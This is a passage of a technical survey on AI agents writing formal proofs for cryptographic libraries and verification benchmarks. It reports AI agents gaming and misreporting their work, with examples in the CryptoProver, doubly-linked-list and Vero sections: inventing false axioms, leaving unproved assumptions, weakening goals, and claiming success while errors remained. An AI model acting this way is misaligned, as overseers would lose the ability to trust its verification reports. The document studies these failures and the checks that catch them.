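SymCrypt is gradually moving from C to Rust. The Rust compiler enforces ownership rules: while a function has permission to modify data, no other part of the program may read or change it. In HACL*, the addition routine needs preconditions that its two buffers still exist and do not overlap. In safe Rust, the compiler guarantees both conditions, which removes much of the proof work about memory.

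A tool called Charon extracts the Rust compiler's internal representation of the program, and Aeneas translates it into a pure function in Lean, which only computes a result from its inputs and changes no memory. This example, adapted from the SymCrypt paper, reduces a number modulo 3,329, the prime used in ML-KEM. ML-KEM is a standard based on Kyber and is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

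```rust
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let q = (*x * 1_290_168) >> 32;
    *x -= q * 3329;
}
```

```lean
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let a ← x * 1290168#u64
  let q ← a >>> 32#i32
  let b ← q * 3329#u64
  x - b
```

The Rust function overwrites `x`, while the Lean function returns the new value. Any arithmetic step may fail, for example by overflowing, and `Result` records whether one did. The theorem about `reduce` is that for any x below 2 · 3329, no step fails and the result is x mod 3329.

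The routine avoids a slow division by multiplying by 1,290,168, which is 2³²/3329 rounded up. Since 1,290,168 · 3329 = 2³² + 1976,

$$\frac{1290168\,x}{2^{32}} = \frac{x}{3329} + \frac{1976\,x}{3329 \cdot 2^{32}}.$$

For x below 2 · 3329, the last term is less than one millionth. The fraction x/3329 is at least 1/3329 short of the next whole number, so this error is too small to change the result of rounding down. So `q` is the exact quotient, and subtracting `q` times 3329 leaves the remainder. Lean proves this automatically.

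Aeneas does not handle raw pointers or concurrency, and supports only some unsafe Rust code. People write trusted models for functions that need these features. The team also modelled 133 operations, mostly special processor instructions, by transcribing the manufacturers' documentation, and tested many of the models against real hardware. The proofs cover 64-bit Intel-type and Arm processors. Charon compiles the code once for each and merges the results, so a single theorem covers every version.

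### What agents and experts did for SymCrypt

Each verification project begins with a formal specification of the standard, which an agent may draft. Experts keep it as close as possible to the standard, line by line, so that they can compare the two. They run it on official test inputs and prove general properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption. Next, agents write a theorem statement for every Rust function and leave the proofs blank. People review the main statements before agents fill in the proofs. During the proof stage, agents may not change the specification, the axioms or the Rust code without human approval.

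These precautions are necessary because models still try to cheat by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal. Experts need to read only the formal versions of the standards and the trusted instruction models, which total 2,827 lines. Nobody needs to read the roughly 125,000 lines of proof steps.

Agents could also handle a proof that needed a real idea. ML-KEM fills an array of 256 numbers from a stream of pseudo-random bytes. It takes 12 bits at a time and discards any value of 3,329 or more. In principle the stream might never supply enough small values, and then the program would loop forever. An argument by Manuel Barbosa and Peter Schwabe rules this out:

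- The function that produces the stream scrambles a 1,600-bit state, and no two states lead to the same next state. There are finitely many states, so the sequence must eventually return to its start.
- The starting state contains 43 suitably placed groups of three zero bytes. Each group yields two zeros, which the program accepts.
- Three rounds of the cycle therefore supply at least 258 acceptable values, enough for the array.

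The cycle may be astronomically long, so the bound has no practical use, but it lets Lean prove that the program terminates. An agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in less than an hour.

The project has about 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust. Besides ML-KEM, it covers the hash families SHA-2 and SHA-3, AES-GCM encryption, the signature scheme ML-DSA, the key-agreement method FrodoKEM and several constructions that combine such algorithms. Much of this code is experimental. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, test builds of Windows contain the verified ML-KEM and SHA-3 code, about 4,100 lines in total.

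| | HACL* in 2017 | SymCrypt in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,225 lines of C, generated from F* | 16,680 lines of Rust, including 1,957 for instruction models |
| Specification | 801 lines | 2,827 lines |
| All F* or Lean | 23,727 lines | 237,160 lines |
| Authors of the proofs | Researchers | Mostly AI agents |
| Proof checking | F* and Z3 | Lean's proof kernel and two compiled decision procedures |
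| Functional correctness | Proved | Proved |
| Secret independence | Proved for the F* source and preserved in C | Not proved |

No theorem rules out timing leaks in SymCrypt (last row), so the newer proofs cover fewer vulnerability classes than HACL*'s did. SymCrypt's programmers instead write in a style meant to avoid these leaks, and the team looks for them in the compiled code with fuzzing and symbolic execution. The trusted base still includes the Rust compiler, Charon and Aeneas.

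Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying code from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust. At three dollars a line, the whole project would cost about $50,000. Early in the project, one component of ML-KEM took about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, write and verify a further algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. That review takes little less human time than the person-week HACL* needed for a simple algorithm. The saving would be much larger if the estimate also held for something as complex as ML-DSA, whose proofs run to 35,000 lines. Ho and colleagues do not try to measure productivity, because both the tools and the models changed too much during the project. On seven hard proofs, Claude Opus 5 was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and 2.5 times cheaper.

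Verification did not make the code slow. The Rust version of SHA-3 is 8% faster than SymCrypt's C version, and the main ML-KEM operations are 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The Rust version of SHA-256 is about 40% slower because the C version uses hand-optimised vector instructions.

The proofs also exposed bugs. In SHA-3's variable-length output mode, a request for more output could overwrite bytes that the same call had just written. SymCrypt's engineers found this bug independently by comparing implementations. A more dangerous bug was in FrodoKEM's comparison routine, which collects differences between 16-bit numbers in `diff`, much like the tag comparison above. The routine must then convert zero to 255, meaning "equal", and any other value to 0. The code subtracted 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, shifted the result right by 8 bits and kept the lowest byte. If `diff` is 65,535, this gives 255, so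 the routine reports very different arrays as equal. The shift should have been 16 bits. The faulty routine was secret independent, so only the proof of functional correctness could reveal the error.

### Proofs for two production Rust libraries

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (August 2026), Sun, Fong and colleagues applied AI provers to code from outside their team. Their system, CryptoProver, gives a coding agent the Rust code, contracts (preconditions and postconditions) for the public functions, and a library of trusted mathematical facts. The agent may not change the executable code. It writes all the intermediate statements and proofs, and Verus checks them.

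The main target was curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that the messaging app Signal uses. With Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver finished the proof in 11.4 hours for $466.99. Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors, and the proof relied on 48 axioms, all from the trusted library. With the older Opus 4.8, the same task took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55. An earlier proof of curve25519-dalek had taken three people five months. Sun and colleagues caution against comparing CryptoProver directly with that effort, because people had already supplied the contracts, the trusted library and the order in which to prove the modules. The system had also been tuned on curve25519-dalek.

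The second target, RustCrypto's ChaCha20 code, had no earlier proof. Humans wrote a specification from the standard, and the agent completed the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proofs cover the portable version of the code, not the faster ones that use vector instructions.

After 52 hours and $1,452, an early version of CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97.1% of the obligations in curve25519-dalek. But a manual audit found that 11 proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, and that 5 others had caused proofs in neighbouring modules to fail. Ten of the 11 axioms were false. One stated, without any precondition, that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve.

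The prompt had forbidden new axioms and damage to other modules, but no program enforced those rules. A program did check a third rule, against changing the specification, and that rule held through all 451 rounds of work. The final system checks every rule automatically. It rejects new axioms, re-verifies each edited file and blocks attempts to recover the original proofs from the project's history. The model could have written the proofs without inventing axioms, since in a fresh session it proved corrected versions of all 11 for $45.

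Sun and colleagues also gave Fable 5 the main task without CryptoProver's checks and tools. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported success, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained.

The agents' proofs may be harder to maintain. In a separate run on curve25519-dalek, the agent's proofs were shorter than the human ones but called Verus's heuristic solver for nonlinear arithmetic 409 times, compared with 92 in the human proofs. Such calls can time out after small changes, and it is then hard to tell which step failed.

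As with SymCrypt, the results don't cover timing leaks. On 29 November 2026, the Rust package advisory database RustSec listed an arithmetic bug in curve25519-dalek's code for processors with AVX-512 vector instructions. It is unclear whether any proof covered that code.

### Defects in HACL* and libcrux

The verified parts of HACL* have had few known bugs. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that in nine years the project twice found mistakes in its specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C code (about 1,800 lines) that accompanies the generated code, for instance in how it handled byte order on platforms the project did not test.

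Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also known as CE Labs, maintains a successor called libcrux, which Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH use. It combines HACL* code translated into Rust with newly written Rust for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A tool called hax translates the new code into F* for verification. A public dispute about libcrux began on 5 February 2026, when Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code, published *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*. Nadim Kobeissi of the same firm later collected 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. His *Verification Theatre* (2026) places nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The table shows seven of the 13.

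| Defect | Inside the proved part? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Byte order differed between versions of the code | No | Decryption failures in Signal |
| Missing check on public keys | No | An attacker could make session keys predictable |
| Message counter in hpke-rs wrapped to zero | No | Reuse of numbers that must never repeat |
| Wrong rounding constant for ML-KEM | Yes, in the specification | Rust code was correct |
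| Missing step in ML-KEM encryption | Yes, in the specification | Rust code was correct |
| False lemma about 12-bit numbers | Nominally, but the default build skipped the proof | The claimed proof was invalid |
| Wrong model of multiplication for ML-DSA | Yes, in the specification | Proofs that relied on it were unsound |

The 32-bit counter in hpke-rs had the same wraparound fault as the copying routine. In release builds, it silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library then encrypted new messages with numbers it had already used under the same key, which lets an attacker forge messages or, with some ciphers, read them. A proof that the addition never overflows would have ruled this out, but nobody had attempted one for that code.

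Bhargavan replied on 12 February that libcrux was still a pre-release library with unverified parts, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. He acknowledged his own mistake in a fallback for a special processor instruction and a defect in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code, and promised more precise documentation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) responded by citing the three ML-KEM entries in the table, and objected that his reply did not address the repeated counter and three other faults.

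The rounding constant shows what had gone wrong. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands a compressed value y with the formula

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor.$$

The F* specification had 1664 in place of $2^{d-1}$, so for d = 1 and y = 0 it gave 832, where the standard requires 0. The Rust code used the correct formula, so any attempt to prove that it met this specification would have failed and exposed the error. But a build setting made F* accept the relevant module without checking its proof, and the same setting hid the missing encryption step.

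According to the false lemma, 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The build skipped that proof by default because it was slow, although the project's status page listed the module as fully verified. Bhargavan's statement is defensible about ML-KEM's executable code, since these three faults did not make it compute anything wrong, but it is misleading about verification because F* had never checked those proofs.

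Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) added the ML-DSA entry a week later. The faulty specification of a vector instruction made an axiom false, and a prover can derive any statement from a false axiom. SymCrypt also depends on trusted instruction models. The article also describes two places outside the proved part where the running ML-DSA code violated the standard.

Cryspen fixed several of the faults. Its 12 February advisory, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), lists the changes and credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the issues. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side.

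*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, April 2026) describes gaps between Rust code and the F* model that hax generates from it. Where the two differ, F* can correctly verify the model while the Rust program remains insecure. SymCrypt's proofs similarly depend on Charon and Aeneas to translate Rust into Lean.

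## How well AI systems write proofs in Dafny, Verus, F* and Rocq

Success rates for AI proof writing depend heavily on how much of the work people do in advance. Before CryptoProver started on curve25519-dalek, for example, people had written the code, its contracts and a library of mathematical facts. In most benchmarks, the AI system is given the code and its specification and writes only the proof. In some, it is given the specification and writes both the code and the proof, and in very few it writes the specification as well. A high score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how well a system would do on the other two.

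### Generate, check, repair

Nearly all of these systems follow the same procedure. A language model reads the code and its specification, then writes the loop invariants, assertions and lemmas (smaller theorems that the main proof relies on) that the verifier needs. If the verifier returns errors, the model revises its work and resubmits it until the verifier accepts the proof or the budget runs out.

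How well the loop works depends on what the model can learn from an error. Verifiers built on SMT solvers often report little more than which statement failed and where. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExVerus*, describe a system that adds counterexamples, specific values for which the statement fails. One of their examples is a Rust program that fills an array `a` with N ones and then adds them up in `sum[0]`. The specification requires the total to be at most N. Here is the second loop with the model's first attempt at invariants, slightly simplified:

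```rust
let mut i = 0;
while i < N
    invariant
        i <= N,
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < N ==> a[k] == 1,
        sum[0] <= i,
{
    if i == 0 { sum.set(0, 0); }
    else { sum.set(0, sum[0] + a[i]); }
    i = i + 1;
}
```

Verus rejected the last invariant as "not satisfied before loop". The invariant holds after every pass, but it may not hold before the first one, because the program sets `sum[0]` to zero only during that pass. Until then, `sum[0]` contains whatever value the caller left there. AutoVerus, an earlier system that works from error messages, failed to fix this error in 16 attempts.

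ExVerus produced counterexamples such as i = 0, N = 2 and `sum[0]` = 1. The program can really start in this state, so the invariant was false, and the model weakened it to

$$i > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{sum}[0] \le i.$$

Before the first pass, i is 0, so the new invariant requires nothing. The first pass sets `sum[0]` to 0 and i to 1, and every later pass adds 1 to both. When the loop ends, i equals N, and the precondition requires N to be positive, so `sum[0]` is at most N. Verus accepted the proof.

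The solver could in principle supply the counterexamples itself, but in another small example, Verus's translation of the program ran to 7,083 lines and Z3 returned "unknown". The values in its log described an array of 1,681 elements, most of them unspecified. ExVerus instead has the language model write a much smaller query about the program's own variables, for instance with an array of only two elements. The model may get this query wrong, so ExVerus copies the loop body into a separate function, inserts the resulting values and has Verus check whether the invariants hold before and after one iteration.

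A counterexample may also describe a state the program can never reach. The invariants are then true but too weak, and the model has to add one that excludes that state, as i ≤ n did for the copying routine.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ExVerus, which gives the model counterexamples when a proof fails, proved 88.4% of 146 small tasks. A loop that only passed error messages back to the model proved 83.6%. The gap was wider on 68 harder tasks, at 41.2% against 29.4%. Counterexamples help, but a strong model can often correct its proofs from error messages alone.

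### Early results on small programs

DafnyBench (2024) tests whether a model can restore the hints that the verifier needs after they are removed from existing Dafny programs. *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, by Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), reports that a later system, DafnyPro, reached 86% on DafnyBench with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 16 points above the previous best. Researchers working on F* in 2024 had models write whole definitions along with their proofs. AutoVerus (OOPSLA 2025) imitates a human expert by drafting a proof, refining it with general advice and then debugging it using the verifier's errors. The 2025 "vericoding" benchmark compared how well models write both code and proof from a formal specification in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

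A system's old score can be misleading once the verifier has changed. In *KVerus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran AutoVerus with Claude Sonnet 4 on the same 150 small tasks under two releases of Verus. It proved 129 with the March 2025 release but only 87 with the August 2025 release, which began requiring explicit `decreases` clauses. KVerus, which looks up current Verus documentation while it works, proved 130 with the March release and 132 with the August release.

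### Proofs about existing code

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) uses 849 functions and lemmas from eight Verus projects that build real systems, including operating systems, storage systems and a memory allocator. Each task is a single file containing everything the proof depends on, with the human proof removed. The average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 in AutoVerus's benchmark. The table shows the results for general coding agents with a short prompt.

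| Model | Release | Tasks proved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 17% | $0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64% | $6.70 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% | $13.70 |

The team also built a specialised agent with more than 16 components for different kinds of reasoning. It raised o4-mini's score from 17% to 41% but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%. This suggests that elaborate guidance helps weak models but hinders strong ones, although part of Sonnet 4.5's loss may come from the agent's limit of 20 steps or 20 minutes per task.

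*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, July 2026) reached the same conclusion for Rocq. Its authors gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, and the agent proved all of them. Earlier AI systems for Rocq, which usually had the model follow a fixed strategy such as proposing one proof step at a time, proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in different benchmarks. An earlier Galois report on Claude Code, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, had found that it could sometimes write proofs.

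The agent's main target was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. A single lemma in Iris can take an expert hours or days to prove. If Rocq rejected a proof, the agent received the failing line, the error message and the statement still to be proved, and could retry up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules, 79.2% of them on the first attempt. The hardest lemma took 4.7 hours, and the whole run took about 380 hours. The agent also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries and all 318 in a library about regular languages, of which earlier systems had proved about one in eight.

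This result is stronger than those of the seL4 experiments with Isabelle, but in both cases experts had already divided the problem into lemmas. How the problem is divided affects the success rate. Kan and colleagues compared three Rocq files containing 49 lemmas with a Lean version that divides the same mathematics into 72 smaller ones. First attempts succeeded for 90.3% of the Lean lemmas and 75.5% of the Rocq ones.

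### Finding the lemmas

To measure how much the supplied lemmas help, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues removed them from the 460 tasks whose human-written proofs used at least one. Sonnet 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 71% to 57%, and Opus 4.5's fell from 92% to 87%. On the hardest project, a controller for the cluster-management system Kubernetes, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the tasks without the supplied lemmas, at an average cost of $96 each.

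*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) gradually removes the human-written proof, creating a series of levels for each target in six Verus projects. At level 1, the agent has to prove a single missing lemma. At the last level, it has only the target and its specification, and must invent every lemma itself. For example, one function of a few lines checks that a list is in order and contains no value more than twice. Its human-written proof uses 17 lemmas, which give 24 levels.

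In results reported in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with a budget of $5 per attempt, solved the last level for 52 of 60 sampled targets but reliably solved only 35% of the levels. The figures differ because most targets depend on few lemmas and have few levels, while the failures were mostly on targets with many levels. The longest target has 894 of the sample's 2,784 levels. The budget may also have limited the agent, since Opus 4.5 spent $96 per task on its hardest project.

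The successful proofs rarely contained the lemmas that had been hidden. GPT-6 Sol usually found a different way to divide the problem.

### What makes a repository harder

A proof about one function in a large project may depend on definitions and lemmas in many other files. *VeruSAGE-Bench* collects these for the model. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) leaves its 500 Lean tasks in their original repositories, so the model has to find the relevant definitions and lemmas itself. Project lemmas often lack explanations, and a model that reads the whole repository has to pick out a few useful facts from thousands of irrelevant ones.

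KVerus deals with this by building a map of which definitions depend on which. Starting from the target function, it follows the map for up to three steps and includes what it finds in the prompt. It also has the model describe each undocumented lemma in plain English so it can search for lemmas by meaning. With Sonnet 4, KVerus proved 183 of 359 repository tasks (51.0%) in at least one of three runs. The same model proved 16 (4.5%) with only repeated prompting and error messages.

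CortenMM, the memory-management module of Asterinas, an operating system kernel written in Rust, was the hardest of the three repositories. Its tasks average 13.9 lemmas, and KVerus proved 52 of the 166. It proved 10 without the dependency map and 7 without the lemma search. Newer agents may need less of this support, since GPT-6 Sol had to navigate the repositories in *SeVerus* on its own.

Liu and colleagues also used KVerus on unverified parts of CortenMM. It wrote 1,387 lines of proof covering 23 functions and lemmas, or 21.0% of the module's proof code, and the Asterinas developers accepted them after review. CortenMM's proofs needed eight updates in six months to match new versions of Verus.

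A large function can also cause the solver to time out on a true statement, because the more facts the solver has available, the more combinations it may try. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a graph algorithm whose main routine had 36 timeouts. The agent hid most definitions from the solver and supplied the necessary facts through separate lemmas. This eliminated all the timeouts and cut the solver's work from about 2.1 billion units to 144 million.

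### Writing code and proof together

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 43 Lean repositories adapted from real projects in Python, Dafny, Verus and Coq. The data types, function signatures and 2,705 specifications are fixed, and the agent has 90 minutes per repository to write the functions and prove that they meet every specification.

The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. The number of completed repositories is the better measure for a security certificate, because even one unproved specification may leave a serious bug undetected.

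The failures clustered in a few repositories, each of which had many unproved specifications that depended on the same missing invariant. The agent therefore completed repositories far more often than it would have if failures were independent. With an independent 87.3% chance of proving each specification, it would complete an average repository, which has 63, about once in 5,000 tries. In completed repositories, a median of about 74% of the proof lines belonged to helper lemmas, and most of these repositories reused a single lemma for five or more specifications. In the other runs, the success rate was 83.9% for specifications that needed no helper lemma and 50.6% for those that depended on a chain of four or more.

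An agent that writes the code can also choose code that is easy to verify. In five cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. The simpler code met the specifications because they set no requirement for speed. Overall, though, this freedom made little difference. GPT-5.5 completed 27 repositories when it wrote the code itself and 25 when the code was given.

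The Dafny study, from November 2026, shows what agents can do with more time and some human help. Wesselink and colleagues started from published descriptions of algorithms and used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 in Claude Code. The agent drafted a specification, which a person reviewed and locked against changes. The agent then wrote the program, tested its invariants on random inputs in a Python copy, and wrote the proof. This testing saved effort. Seven proof obligations still failed after the agent had tried every technique for helping the solver, and all seven turned out to be false.

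The team verified 37 algorithms, using more than 74,000 lines of Dafny and 2,300 lemmas. The largest proof took 14 days and 9,731 lines. It verifies the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which determines whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two points, and the team knows of no earlier machine-checked proof. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which finds the largest set of pairs in a network, the human only chose the problem and monitored progress, and the AI finished the proof within a day.

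The proofs succeeded for nearly every algorithm the team attempted, and only one remains unfinished. This success rate can't be compared with a benchmark score, because the team chose the algorithms and kept working until the proofs passed. Some early proofs stalled for weeks, and people suggested changes of strategy. The study also covers algorithms written from scratch in Dafny, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on existing production code, with its manual memory management and optimisations.

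### Writing the specification

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much formal specifications help in ordinary programming. The researchers wrote a formal specification of the correct behaviour for each of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to resolve the issues, and the researchers used hidden tests to check whether it had succeeded. The ranges in the table cover three verification tools.

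| What the agent had to work with | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the repository | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue, the repository and the location of the change | 88.2% |
| The issue, the repository, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Giving the agent a correct specification raised its success rate by about ten percentage points. Only about three of those points came from the specification revealing which functions to change. The agent's own specifications made no difference. In a separate test, only 56% of them passed an audit by other language models. The most common fault was describing part of the required behaviour correctly but omitting the rest, so a program could meet the specification without fixing the bug. The verifier cannot detect these omissions, but methods for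 measuring a specification's strength can expose some of them.

A wrong specification is easier to notice than an incomplete one because the proof may fail. KVerus proved 10 of the 15 state transitions in CortenMM's model of memory locking. When people examined the other five, they found mistakes in the specifications, not missing proof steps.

Agents can also fill gaps in a proof with assumptions. Antoneac and colleagues had Claude specify and verify a doubly linked list in Rust, a chain of items that each refer to the next and previous ones. An early version contained 75 `assume` statements, which Verus accepts without proof. After four rounds of work, Verus reported 45 successful checks and no errors, but 11 assumptions remained that Claude could not prove. All 11 concerned how following the chain corresponds to the abstract list it represents. A user who looked only at the error count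 would have missed these assumptions. Several of the benchmarks above reject such shortcuts automatically. In *Vero*, 14% of GPT-5.5's failures to prove a specification were rejections for cheating.

### Could the models have memorised the proofs?

Most benchmark proofs come from public repositories, so a model may have seen them in training. *VeruSAGE-Bench* offers the best check, because one of its eight projects, the operating system Atmosphere, was not yet public when the experiments began in November 2025. On the 157 Atmosphere tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 93% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 83%, almost the same as their overall scores of 94% and 81%. Memorisation therefore can't explain much of the success on Verus.

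Yang, Sun and colleagues instead disguised the programs by renaming variables, inserting code that does nothing and rearranging the control flow, which produced 266 new tasks. With only error messages as feedback, Sonnet 4.5 proved 86.8% of these and 83.6% of the originals. GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 43.2% on the originals to 28.6% on the new tasks. It may have relied more on memorization, or it may have had more trouble with the messier code.

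The evidence for Rocq is weaker. Kan and colleagues tested their agent on 72 lemmas from Iris that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and it proved them all. But Rocq proofs of the same mathematics were public, so the agent may have known the arguments and needed only to translate them. *Vero*'s repositories have no public Lean proofs either, though some have proofs in other languages.

The Dafny study is the most exposed to training-data contamination, since its algorithms appear in many textbooks. Wesselink and colleagues say they don't know how much this helped. The work on Edmonds' algorithm also drew on a detailed Isabelle proof. In *SWE-Proof*, the fixes for all 500 issues were public, which could inflate the 85.0% baseline. The ten-point gain from a correct specification is less affected, because the agent worked on the same issues with and without that specification.

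Some of the proofs did not exist before an AI system wrote them. For example, KVerus contributed 23 new proofs to CortenMM. In work by Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, models completed 33 proofs that human experts had left unfinished in an operating system project.

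## A security stack in Ada/SPARK written and proved by AI agents

The agents in the Dafny study wrote both programs and proofs, but only for textbook algorithms. Tobias Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents doing the same for security software that runs without an operating system. They wrote classical and quantum-resistant cryptography and software that relies on it, including TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, and IKEv2, which sets up keys for virtual private networks. They also wrote a client for the Matrix messaging network and code for X.509 certificates, which tie a public key to a name. A human supervised the work but wrote no code.

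The agents worked in SPARK, a subset of Ada that restricts pointers and concurrency to make verification feasible. Its verifier is GNATprove. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) had earlier presented Marmaragan, a tool that uses a language model to add annotations to existing Ada code. Marmaragan discharged every open proof obligation in 50.7% of its benchmark cases. Philipp's agents instead started from published standards and wrote the implementation, contracts, tests and proof structure themselves.

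### Absence of run-time errors

GNATprove can look for run-time errors before anyone has written a specification, because the rules of Ada already define them. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity*, a tutorial from a company that develops SPARK, shows how many can occur in a single statement:

```ada
A (I + J) := P / Q;
```

The array `A` holds natural numbers, and the other variables may be any integers. Five things can go wrong:

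- `I + J` is too large for an integer.
- `I + J` fits in an integer but lies outside the array.
- `Q` is 0.
- `P` is the lowest possible integer and `Q` is −1. Integers extend one further below zero than above it, so the result doesn't fit.
- The quotient is negative, so `A` cannot hold it.

An Ada compiler normally inserts a check for each of these, and the program raises an exception if one fails. GNATprove turns each check into a proof obligation for solvers such as Z3. If the solvers prove every obligation, the developer can safely leave the checks out of the compiled program.

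AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* calls this guarantee the Silver level and recommends it as the default target for critical software. The guarantee rules out buffer overflows and reads of uninitialised data, but it does not cover running out of memory, including stack space. It also permits wraparound in Ada's modular types, which wrap by definition and are common in cryptographic code. A message counter of such a type could return to zero, as the one in hpke-rs did, without a run-time error.

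Code without run-time errors can still give wrong answers. This routine is meant to compare a message's correct 16-byte tag with the one that arrived:

```ada
type Tag is array (1 .. 16) of Byte;

function Tags_Match (A, B : Tag) return Boolean is
begin
   for I in Tag'Range loop
      if A (I) = B (I) then
         return True;
      end if;
   end loop;
   return False;
end Tags_Match;
```

The routine accepts a tag as soon as a single byte matches. An attacker who sends random tags would succeed about once in 16 tries, where a correct routine would allow one success in 2¹²⁸. But `I` always lies between 1 and 16, and comparing two bytes cannot fail, so the routine has no run-time errors. GNATprove can detect the mistake only if someone adds a postcondition to the function's declaration:

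```ada
with Post => Tags_Match'Result = (A = B)
```

At the first `return`, GNATprove must now prove that two tags are equal whenever they agree in one position. This is false, so the proof fails. A corrected routine would need a loop invariant stating that all bytes so far agree. Neither the default checks nor this postcondition covers timing leaks.

AdaCore's Gold level adds proofs of selected properties like this one. At the Platinum level, the contracts describe everything the code must do. AdaCore considers that level seldom practical because of the cost.

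### What the 49,280 obligations cover

GNATprove proved 49,280 proof obligations for Philipp's collection, which has about 77,700 lines of code. It proved functional correctness for selected cryptographic primitives, the basic algorithms used to build protocols. For everything else, including the protocols and the Matrix client, it proved only the absence of run-time errors.

The number of proof obligations depends more on the size of the code than on the strength of the guarantee. The assignment to `A` produces five obligations, while the postcondition that distinguishes a secure tag comparison from an insecure one adds only one, about the result.

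The weaker guarantee is still useful for code that reads data from untrusted sources. A TLS client has to parse a server's certificate before it knows who sent it, so a buffer overflow in the parser could let any attacker who can answer the connection take control of the client. The proof rules out that attack if its assumptions about the compiler and hardware hold, but it does not show that the client rejects a forged certificate.

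### An encoder that dropped half the secret

One defect that GNATprove could not detect was in the agents' version of FrodoKEM, a key-agreement method that SymCrypt also implements. The sender chooses a random secret string u and hides it in a grid of 64 numbers, which the receiver decodes with a private key. *FrodoKEM* (Longa, Bos and colleagues, 2025) defines three sizes, and the larger ones put more bits of u into each number, but the agents' encoder always used two bits per number.

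| Version | Length of u | Correct bits per number | Bits of u that a two-bit encoder uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM-640 | 128 | 2 | 128 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | 192 | 3 | 128 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 256 | 4 | 128 |

With b bits per number, the encoder reads positions 0 to 64b − 1 of u. If b is always 2, the last position is 127, which exists in all three versions, so every bounds obligation is true. The opposite mistake, always using four bits, would make the proof fail because the encoder would read up to position 255 of a 128-bit string.

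In FrodoKEM-1344, the two-bit encoder leaves half of u out of the message, so the receiver cannot recover u. In FrodoKEM, the receiver re-encrypts the decoded string and compares the result with the message. If the two differ, the receiver derives its key from a random value of its own. The two sides then hold different keys and cannot communicate.

The fault could become a hidden weakness if the decoder also assumed two bits per number and both sides set the rest of u to zero. The two sides would agree on a key, and any test of the module against itself would pass. But u would have only 2¹²⁸ possible values instead of 2²⁵⁶, and anyone who guessed it could compute the key from public data. The secret in the largest version would be no harder to guess than in the smallest, and the code would still have no run-time errors.

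Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published results for fixed inputs, can expose both faults. They have to include the larger versions, because two bits per number is correct for FrodoKEM-640.

A proof of functional correctness would also expose the fault, but only if its specification gave the right number of bits. Philipp attributes the defect to a gap between the specification and the standard, and suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable formal specifications. The agents would then be less likely to misread a table or a sentence.

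### Checks around the prover

Another defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Its key exchange gives both sides a shared secret K and a value H, which is a hash of K and the handshake data. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Protocol*, specify that each key is

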